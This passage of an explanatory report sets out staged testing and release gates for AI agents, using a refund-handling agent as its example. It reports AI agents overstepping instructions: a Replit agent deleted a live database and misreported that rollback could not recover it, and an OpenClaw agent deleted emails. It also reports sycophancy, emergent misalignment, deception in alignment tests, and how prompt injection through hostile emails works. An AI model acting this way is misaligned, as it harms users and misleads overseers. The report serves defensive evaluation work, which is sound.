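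Variation means more testing, but the method still works. The shop needs many different cases and several runs of each, and its criterion should specify how many cases must pass every run. It can also use ordinary code instead of the model for the most important decisions. Code that compares a refund with the price of the order gives the same answer every time.

### When the input gives orders

The refund agent is open to indirect prompt injection, because any stranger can send it an email containing instructions that it might follow. A cruise controller doesn't have this weakness, since even a wrong reading from its speed sensor can't make it steer off the road.

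The attacks still work fairly often. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of hostile instructions in the data that agents read, 19.6% of attacks succeeded according to an AI judge and 15.4% according to a rule-based check. These agents had no added defences, so a product with filters might do better. Newer or more capable models were not consistently safer. The AI judge counted 26.3% of attacks on GPT-5 as successful and 12.6% on GPT-5.4. The rate for the small GPT-5-Nano was only 8.4%, perhaps because a weaker model is also worse at carrying out an attacker's task.

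Figures from different tests are hard to compare. The security company Gray Swan tested the Beam model for its developer by taking 85 recorded agent runs, inserting hostile text and letting the model continue from there. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that replaying one model's run on another can produce unexpected behaviour, which is the usual weakness of an open-loop test. Gray Swan had also trained its attacking system against Claude models, so the system may have been better at fooling them.

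Li and colleagues surveyed 40 agent-safety benchmarks, ran twelve models on four of them, and compared the rankings. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Some disagreement is expected because the four benchmarks cover different risks, but a shop can't use a general safety score to choose a model that resists hostile emails.

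The larger problem is statistical. The rule of three assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones, but an attacker looks for cases that don't. Suppose the shop's agent has handled 3,000 ordinary emails without an error. This says almost nothing about an email that somebody wrote to deceive it. If such an email works 1% of the time, an attacker who sends 300 has a

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of succeeding at least once, and can then use the same text against every shop with a similar agent.

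Makers of cars and aircraft also worry about attackers, but they can mostly try to keep them out of the control system, whereas the shop's agent has to read emails from strangers. The shop's best defense is to assume that somebody will eventually fool the model, and to limit what a fooled model can do. If the refund tool can refund only orders on the sender's own account, and only to the card that paid for them, a hidden instruction to refund five other customers will fail.

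A stronger design keeps the model that reads the email away from the tools. In CaMeL, which researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, one model writes the plan before any untrusted text arrives, and a second model without tools extracts facts from that text. For the shop, the plan could always be to look up the order, check the policy and refund the original card. The email could still falsely claim that a kettle broke, but it couldn't add a step to the plan. Most of these protections are ordinary code, so engineers can test them in the usual way.

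### What a change invalidates

When engineers change certified aircraft software, they do an impact analysis to work out what the change could affect, including data flow, timing and memory use, and then repeat the relevant tests. This is practical because links between requirements, code and tests show what depends on what, and because barriers between programs stop a change to the in-flight entertainment system from affecting the flight controls. The method can fail, as Boeing's late change to MCAS showed, but engineers can at least trace these links.

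A language model has no such barriers. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. An impact analysis based on the subject of the training data would have directed testers to programming tasks and missed the problem.

An ordinary model upgrade can also affect performance more in one industry than in another. On the 507 business tasks, the newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded less often than GPT-5.4. The success rate fell from 76% to 72% in retail and from 63% to 47% in car insurance. A company that saw only the retail result might have accepted the upgrade for both.

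Lonkar treats an agent as a combination of its model, instructions, memory, tools, control logic and rules, any of which can change its behaviour. This suggests a rough impact analysis for the refund agent:

| Change | Earlier results that should still hold | What the shop should test again |
|---|---|---|
| A repair inside the refund tool that leaves its replies and timing the same | Tests of the model's decisions | The tool, and a few complete cases |
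| A refund limit of $50 instead of $100 | Code tests of the other tools | The limit, and cases above or near it |
| A new sentence in the instructions | Code tests of all the tools | Every kind of case |
| A new tool that issues discount codes | Code tests of the existing tools | The new tool, and every kind of case |
| A new model | Code tests of all the tools | Every kind of case, including hostile emails |

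Testing only the lower refund limit isn't enough, because the agent might split a rejected refund into smaller ones. A new tool affects every kind of case because the agent could, for example, start offering discount codes to customers who are owed money.

In Hsu and colleagues' draft, each profile would list, as part of the claim, which changes void it and which require partial retesting. A wider domain, a riskier kind of action, the removal of an important control or a change of model that can alter tested behaviour would normally void the claim. Nobody can yet tell from inspecting a new model which behaviour it will alter, so the shop should assume that every new model voids the claim.

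Full retesting takes many cases. If the old version handles 95% of cases correctly, the shop needs about 8,000 cases per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 94%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Running both versions on the same cases generally reduces the number needed. Lonkar adds that the cases must be fresh. Once developers have used a failed case to improve the agent, a pass on that case is poor evidence of how the agent will handle cases the developers haven't seen.

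The US Food and Drug Administration speeds up some changes to AI medical devices without dropping the tests. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes, their likely effects and the tests each must pass. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The shop could similarly set its tests and criteria before it knows which model it will use next.

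Some changes happen without the shop deciding to make them. The company that supplies the model may retire the old version, and an agent with long-term memory changes a little with every customer. Hsu and colleagues suggest, as an alternative to their list, that a profile could lapse after a set number of days unless somebody confirms or retests it. That seems a sensible addition for any agent with long-term memory.

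### One fault in many copies

A fault in an AI agent can affect many copies at once, and there may be nobody watching them. Engineers usually assume that a failure affects one machine and that somebody can stop it in time. One software update can already put the same fault in thousands of cars, but each car still has its own driver.

Suppose that during a sale the shop runs 50 copies of the agent, each handling two emails a minute, and that a new version wrongly refunds delivery charges. If staff need half an hour to notice and stop it, the copies will have handled

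50 × 2 × 30 = 3,000

emails. Ten members of staff who each answer ten emails an hour would have handled 50.

Average error rates do not show this danger. If staff answer 1,000 emails a day and make independent mistakes in 1% of them, the shop has about ten errors on a typical day. An agent with a shared fault that ruins every answer on one day in 100 also averages ten errors a day, but all 1,000 errors happen on the same day. *Assured autonomy* (2025) similarly argues that speed and scale in automated operations amplify the harm from small errors and rare failures, so expected performance is a weak guide where the stakes are high.

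Testing each agent separately may not reveal a shared fault. Hsu and colleagues describe banks where employees build agents on a common platform; at BNY, 20,000 employees do so. A compromised tool or overly broad access rights would affect every agent at once but appear in none of their individual profiles. The draft therefore gives the platform a separate profile, with limits that no agent on it can exceed. Finding one agent that exceeds those limits would disprove the claim that none can.

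A single agent can also do damage faster than its user can react. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. Although Lemkin had told it to make no more changes, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that a rollback could not recover the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating development databases from live ones automatically. The case supports staged testing more than it counts against it, because the agent was experimenting on the live system.

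A case from February 2026 is more troubling because the user had tested first. Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, had tried an OpenClaw agent on a small practice inbox and then let it work on a real one, with an instruction to ask before acting. The agent started deleting emails, and Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. The real inbox was so large that the software had to summarise the agent's earlier messages to make room, and the summary left out Yue's instruction. The practice inbox was too small to reveal this problem. In their survey of safety benchmarks, Li and colleagues identify a general risk that routine summarising can silently drop a safety instruction, with no attacker involved.

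Conventional software can also fail at this speed. In August 2012, a faulty release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended stock orders, which cost the firm more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. Financial firms use automatic limits to reduce this risk, and the shop can do the same. A single daily refund limit must cover all copies of the agent, because 50 copies with separate $1,000 limits could pay out $50,000. The refund tool should enforce the rule that the agent must ask before acting, so that the rule still applies if a summary leaves it out. Canary releases and short delays before refunds also help.

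A second AI model that checks the agent's work is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the two may make the same mistakes, as separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time.

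### Driving systems that learn

Driving systems built on machine learning share several of these problems. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, even within a stated domain, and *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) calls defining such a domain a continuing challenge for safety-critical AI in general. Retraining a driving network can change its behavior on roads unrelated to the new data, and every car with the update receives the same mistakes. A few stickers on a road sign can also make a network misread it.

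A self-driving car still has a narrower task than an agent built on a language model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts both as agents, but distinguishes those built on language models by their general-purpose abilities. A car can only steer, accelerate and brake, however strange the road. A fixed driving network also usually gives nearly the same output for the same images, and a misleading sign can't normally give it a new destination. The five differences are therefore sharpest in comparison with conventional control software, such as a cruise controller or the spoiler logic of an airliner. Car makers that replace such software with learned systems are starting to face some of the same difficulties as the refund shop.

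## What would a staged pipeline for an AI agent look like?

Researchers published several plans for staged testing of AI agents in 2026, and the plans broadly agree on the order. Qi and colleagues recommend these stages:

1. Offline regression: developers rerun past failures and near misses.
2. Simulation: the agent works with invented websites, documents and emails, some of which contain traps.
3. Sandbox: the agent uses isolated or emulated tools while people and programs attack it.
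4. Shadow mode: the agent sees real inputs but can't change anything.
5. Canary release, with fast rollback.
6. Monitoring after release.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that keep computer services running, describes nearly the same stages. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) covers only the later ones, in which an agent moves from shadow mode to a trial mode, where a person reviews every result, and then to production.

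The plans differ more on what developers may conclude when an agent passes, and on how much evidence a gate should require.

### The weakest necessary evidence

Singh and colleagues define a sandbox by eight components. For the refund agent they might be:

| Component | In the refund agent's sandbox |
|---|---|
| System under test | The model, its instructions and the surrounding software |
| Environment | Copies of the order database and mail server, and simulated customers |
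| Boundary | Virtual machine, network rules and test credentials |
| Inputs the testers control | Emails, order records and injected faults |
| Monitors | Logs of tool calls, database changes and network traffic |
| Interventions | A program that cuts the connection |
| Preserved evidence | Transcripts, with the version of everything that produced them |
| Residual risk | Whatever the test leaves out, such as payment disputes a month later |

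To decide what a test supports, developers first write down a claim. They then list every kind of evidence the claim can't do without, and grade each kind as absent, weak, moderate or strong. The claim can be no stronger than the lowest grade:

strength of claim ≤ min(grades of the necessary evidence)

One of the paper's worked examples is a tool-using agent. The agent does well in WebArena, which consists of working copies of websites, and in ToolSandbox, which has simulated tools that keep records. The developers want to claim that it is safe to use on people's real accounts. Suppose they kept complete records but tested neither hostile instructions nor irreversible actions:

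| Necessary evidence | Grade |
|---|---|
| Records of what the agent did | Strong |
| Ability to repeat the test | Strong |
| Resistance to hostile instructions | Weak |
| Match between consequences in the test and in real use | Weak |
| Proof that permission checks limit what the agent can do on real accounts | Absent |

The claim therefore has no support. The developers can only say that the agent completed the tasks with the access it had in the sandbox. Another million tasks of the same kind wouldn't change that, because they wouldn't test the permission checks. If the developers had averaged the grades, counting absent as 0 and strong as 3, they would have got 1.6, between weak and moderate, and might have gone ahead.

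Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the rule has limits. It gives no probability of harm, and strong grades throughout don't prove that a claim is true, because the parts may interact. The developers also decide which evidence is necessary, so a team in a hurry could leave out inconvenient evidence. Singh and colleagues forbid this, but only a reviewer who knows the product could notice it.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* has a simpler rule that requires no grading. Claims about an agent may not go beyond the highest rung on which developers have tested it. But an agent could spend a month in a canary release without receiving a single hostile email, and this rule alone wouldn't reveal that gap in testing.

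A hard limit outside the model can change which evidence is needed. If the refund tool can only refund the sender's own order to the original card, the shop can claim that a hidden instruction won't refund strangers, even if the model is easy to fool. The shop then mostly needs evidence about the tool. Singh and colleagues warn that such a safeguard must not depend on the part it guards against. If the agent supplies the sender's name to the tool, a fooled agent can supply a false one. The tool should get the sender from the mail server, and the server has to reject forged addresses.

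### How much evidence to demand

Qi and colleagues set out three gates. To pass the first, an agent must not repeat any critical past failure or break any rule in the policy tests. The second, for simulation and sandbox tests, caps the rate of catastrophic events at a limit such as 0.1%. The third, for shadow mode and canary release, requires a "low anomaly rate" and an automatic rollback after a violation. So the criteria become vaguer as the agent gains the power to do harm. The third gate also applies the same criteria to shadow mode and canary release, although only canary release can lose money.

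By the rule of three, supporting the 0.1% figure takes 3,000 test cases without a catastrophe. If the same rate held in live use, a shop with 1,000 refund emails a day would average one catastrophe a day. The live rate should be lower because stress tests contain more traps than ordinary email, but nobody knows by how much.

The checklist by Huo and colleagues, from August 2026, has ten questions but gives no thresholds. Five apply before deployment, including whether the company has set acceptance criteria, run complete tasks in a near-copy of the live system, and decided which actions need a person's approval. Three cover monitoring, complaints and recovery from failed tasks during early deployment. The last two cover whether the company reuses what it has learned and reports how thoroughly it has tested. CHAP also leaves thresholds to whoever runs the agent, but it specifies what to record,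 including how often people override the agent and whether its performance is consistent across teams and shifts.

A general checklist can reasonably leave out thresholds, since refunds and prescriptions need different ones. But two of Huo and colleagues' suggestions could cause problems for the refund agent. The first is to let an agent retry after a failure, which could pay Ana twice if the first refund went through. The second is to add lessons from past cases to the agent's instructions, memory or tools. Each addition changes the system under test, and checking that the agent improves on similar tasks won't show what else has changed.

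Lonkar's scheme of November 2026 deals with such changes directly. The developers first freeze an update as a candidate. It becomes "audit-passed" if it does well on fresh cases and breaks no mandatory rule. It then goes through a canary release before the developers commit to it.

The audit also tests the AI judge. Suppose an update makes the agent's replies sound more confident, and the judge scores confident replies too highly. The update is 10 points worse than the current version on a 100-point scale, but the judge overrates it by 25 points, so it appears 15 points better. Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten updates, about half of them harmful. A gate that relied on this judge's scores accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the series. A gate that first compared the judge with a more reliable procedure, such as careful human scoring, accepted no harmful updates.

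That protection disappears if the comparison uses the wrong cases. When the judge overrated updates by 5 points in the comparison but 25 points in the audit, the corrected gate let harmful updates through in all 3,000 series.

It also requires many test cases. To be confident of accepting an update that exceeds the threshold by 10 points, the shop would need 84,564 cases for each quantity tested, according to Lonkar's formula, and 67,651 of them would be used only to check the judge. The refund shop would need 85 days of email to supply that many. The tenth update would need 158,247 cases, because each new candidate is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. Lonkar describes these figures as conservative. If code can do the scoring, as it can for the amount and order number of a refund, there is no judge to check, and the same formula gives about 4,200 cases for the first update.

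Even then, the audit measures average performance, which can hide a rare disaster. Lonkar recommends giving such events their own limits, so the shop would still have to count wrong payments separately from the average.

| Plan | What it puts in order | How it decides | Evidence that the whole plan works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Evidence for a claim | Lowest necessary grade | Four worked examples, no trials |
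| Qi and colleagues | Test stages | Some numerical limits | None: a recommendation |
| Huo and colleagues | Tasks before, during and after deployment | Ten questions | None: a recommendation |
| Lonkar | States of an update | Statistical bounds, mandatory rules and a canary | Simulated statistics, no real agent |

Companies have used many of the individual stages. Tesla ran its driving software in shadow mode, and physicians approve each prescription that Doctronic's AI renews. But none of the four works reports a trial of its whole plan on a deployed agent, so there is no direct evidence that the gates would stop bad agents and let good ones through.

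### Gates that AI companies have applied

AI companies delay, restrict and withdraw models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the clearest account of a gate that failed. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update did well in offline tests, and the small number of users who received it in a form of canary release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and completed the rollout on 25 April.

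The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, two days later, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy. The trial with users was misleading because people often like being flattered, so the sycophancy probably raised the score. The refund shop could make the same mistake by judging its canary on customer satisfaction, since an agent that refunds everyone would score very well. OpenAI also suspects that the problem came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

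At the time, OpenAI mostly used its tests for deception and false statements to track progress, not to block releases. After the rollback, it promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to stop a launch, even based on testers' impressions. In September 2026 it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had shown deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

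OpenAI has also put gates before training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training after the Hugging Face break-in, and a hold on its largest planned run of that kind. Many tests of GPT-6 Astra had to wait until their sandboxes met a stricter standard. OpenAI then released the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

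Under the same plan, when a monitor reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, staff who received an alert about the agents on the package server let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would need a reason to continue. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates, with hindsight, that the current monitors would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

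In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (research to make models more capable). The wait gives staff time to find problems before a model helps to build its successor. But it ends after 14 days whatever the tests find, so it works as a gate only if someone can extend it. It is also too short to reveal rare failures unless the company runs a great many tests.

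Passing any of these gates leaves much unknown. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### Who can refuse

In each of these cases, the company that built the model made the decision. An aircraft maker also decides when its prototype is ready, but the FAA can withhold permission to fly and, later, the certificate. American car makers are more like AI companies because they certify their own vehicles, but California's DMV could still take Cruise's driverless cars off the road.

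A company that judges its own safeguards can overlook activities they don't cover. The Alignment Forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* makes this objection. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had restored limited internal access to models that work on long tasks, after building new safeguards and testing them itself. A day later it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, which had happened during a test with deployment safeguards switched off. The safeguards may have worked well wherever OpenAI used them, but an outside reviewer could still have asked which activities they didn't cover.

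Authority inside a company can also shift. OpenAI is rewriting the framework that sets its safety thresholds, and in July it dissolved the team responsible for that framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company calls the change streamlining. After the break-in, it also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. An aircraft maker would have settled such rules before the first flight.

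Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. That is a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

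An auditor can find gaps that staff have stopped noticing, but an auditor's objection stops a release only if someone has agreed to act on it. The FAA's delegates are often employees of the manufacturer, which isn't ideal either, but they act on behalf of an agency that can refuse approval. Utah's acne pilot is closer to the FAA's arrangement than the accord is, because Nolla needs the state's written approval to enter each new stage.

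### The refund agent from first test to full release

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) sets out a "contract" for each level of freedom an agent running a computer network might have. Each contract lists the permitted tools, the required evidence, the gates, the rollout duties and the budget. The refund shop can write a similar contract for each test stage.

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 refund emails a day and wants to show that fewer than one case in 1,000 leads to a wrong payment, meaning one for the wrong order, for the wrong amount or against its policy. The agent may refund at most $100 per email, and only to the card that paid. The refund tool enforces both limits and a daily total. All the figures below are illustrative:

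| Stage | What is real | Greatest possible loss | Entry criterion | Sample size | Who can stop it | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mocked tools | The agent | Computing costs | Written domain, criteria and list of forbidden actions | 500 cases, 8 runs each | Test lead | A forbidden action in any run |
| 2. Sandbox | Also copies of the shop's software | Harm to outsiders if the agent escapes | No forbidden action in stage 1 | 1,000 ordinary cases and 300 hostile emails | Security lead; automatic cut-off | Contact with an unlisted address, or a hostile email that causes a payment or leak |
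| 3. Shadow | Also live emails and records | Leaked customer data | No such contact, payment or leak in stage 2 | 4,740 first decisions, 5 days | Privacy officer | A leak, or a second wrong payment proposed |
| 4. Approval | Everything, with a person checking | $20,000 a day, plus leaks | At most one wrong proposal in stage 3 | 7,900 cases, 40 days | Any reviewer | A leak, or a second wrong payment caught |
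| 5. Canary, 1% | Everything | $1,000 a day, plus leaks | At most one wrong payment caught in stage 4 | 300 cases, 30 days | Support staff; head of finance | A leak or any wrong payment |
| 6. Canary, 10% | Everything | $10,000 a day, plus leaks | No wrong payment in stage 5 | 4,740 cases, 48 days | Support staff; head of finance | A leak, or a second wrong payment |
| 7. Full release | Everything | $100,000 a day, plus leaks | At most one wrong payment in stage 6 | 100 random cases checked each day | Support staff; head of finance | A leak, or three wrong payments in a month's sample; a new model goes back to stage 1 |

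The most the shop can lose in a day is the number of emails times $100. Stage 4 handles 200 emails a day, so its limit of $20,000 is higher than the first canary's, but the shop would lose that much only if the reviewers missed a wrong payment in every case. The head of finance has a veto because the finance department bears the losses. The team that built the agent should not be able to overrule that veto.

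A run of 3,000 cases with no errors would support the claim, but the shop plans from the start for about 4,740 so that one error doesn't end the stage.

Stage 4 needs more cases because the shop counts only the errors that reviewers catch. If they catch a share *c* of the errors, the sample has to grow to

*n* = 4,740 / *c*

With *c* = 0.6, that is 7,900 cases. The shop would estimate *c* by planting wrong proposals and counting how many its reviewers caught. If they caught 30 of 50, the true share could be as low as about 46%, which would require about 10,300 cases. If they caught only 14%, the share of dangerous commands that people caught in Anthropic's test, the shop would need about 34,000.

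Several strict gates in a row also stop good agents. An agent that makes one wrong payment in 10,000 cases has a tenth of the allowed error rate and would pass stages 3 to 6 on the first attempt about 75% of the time. An agent that makes one wrong payment in 2,000 cases has half the allowed error rate but would pass only about 3% of the time. The shop could reasonably relax the limit in stage 3, because a person still checks every payment in the next stage.

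The four live stages before full release take about four months, not counting the wait for late disputes. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. At that pace, a shop that restarted testing for every new model would never finish. It should expect to run an older model while it tests a newer one, and to skip some versions.

### Where the evidence is weakest

The numbers in the table look equally firm, but some of the gates would tell the shop much less than others.

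The 4,000 runs in stage 1 cover only 500 cases. Repeating each case shows whether the agent is consistent, but it doesn't add kinds of request the testers never thought of. The simulated customers are also easier to deal with than real ones.

Stage 3 provides evidence only about the agent's first decisions. The shop can't see how the agent handles Ana's reply until stage 4.

The first canary is a weak test of the error rate. An agent that makes a wrong payment in one case in 200, five times the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of completing 300 cases without making one. The stage is still useful because it may reveal problems that no earlier stage could produce, such as a bank that rejects the refunds, while limiting the shop's losses to $1,000 a day.

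Stage 6 gives the best evidence about ordinary customers, since the agent acts alone and its mistakes have real effects. But this evidence depends on someone noticing the mistakes, and a customer who receives too much money may not complain. Staff should therefore check every one of these refunds rather than wait for disputes. Results from forty-eight days in spring may also be weak evidence of how the agent would perform in the weeks after Christmas.

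The gate after stage 2 is the least reliable predictor, because an attacker will try to write an email unlike the 300 in the test. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* points out a related weakness in real data, which overrepresent incidents that somebody detected and recorded. The shop's test cases won't include a successful attack that nobody noticed.

The shop therefore has to rely mainly on the refund tool's limits to protect it from hostile emails. Engineers should retest these limits after every change to the tool, for example with requests for $100.00 and $100.01. Leaks are harder to prevent this way because no simple rule can identify every sentence that reveals something about another customer. The shop may want a person to keep approving replies long after small refunds have stopped needing approval.
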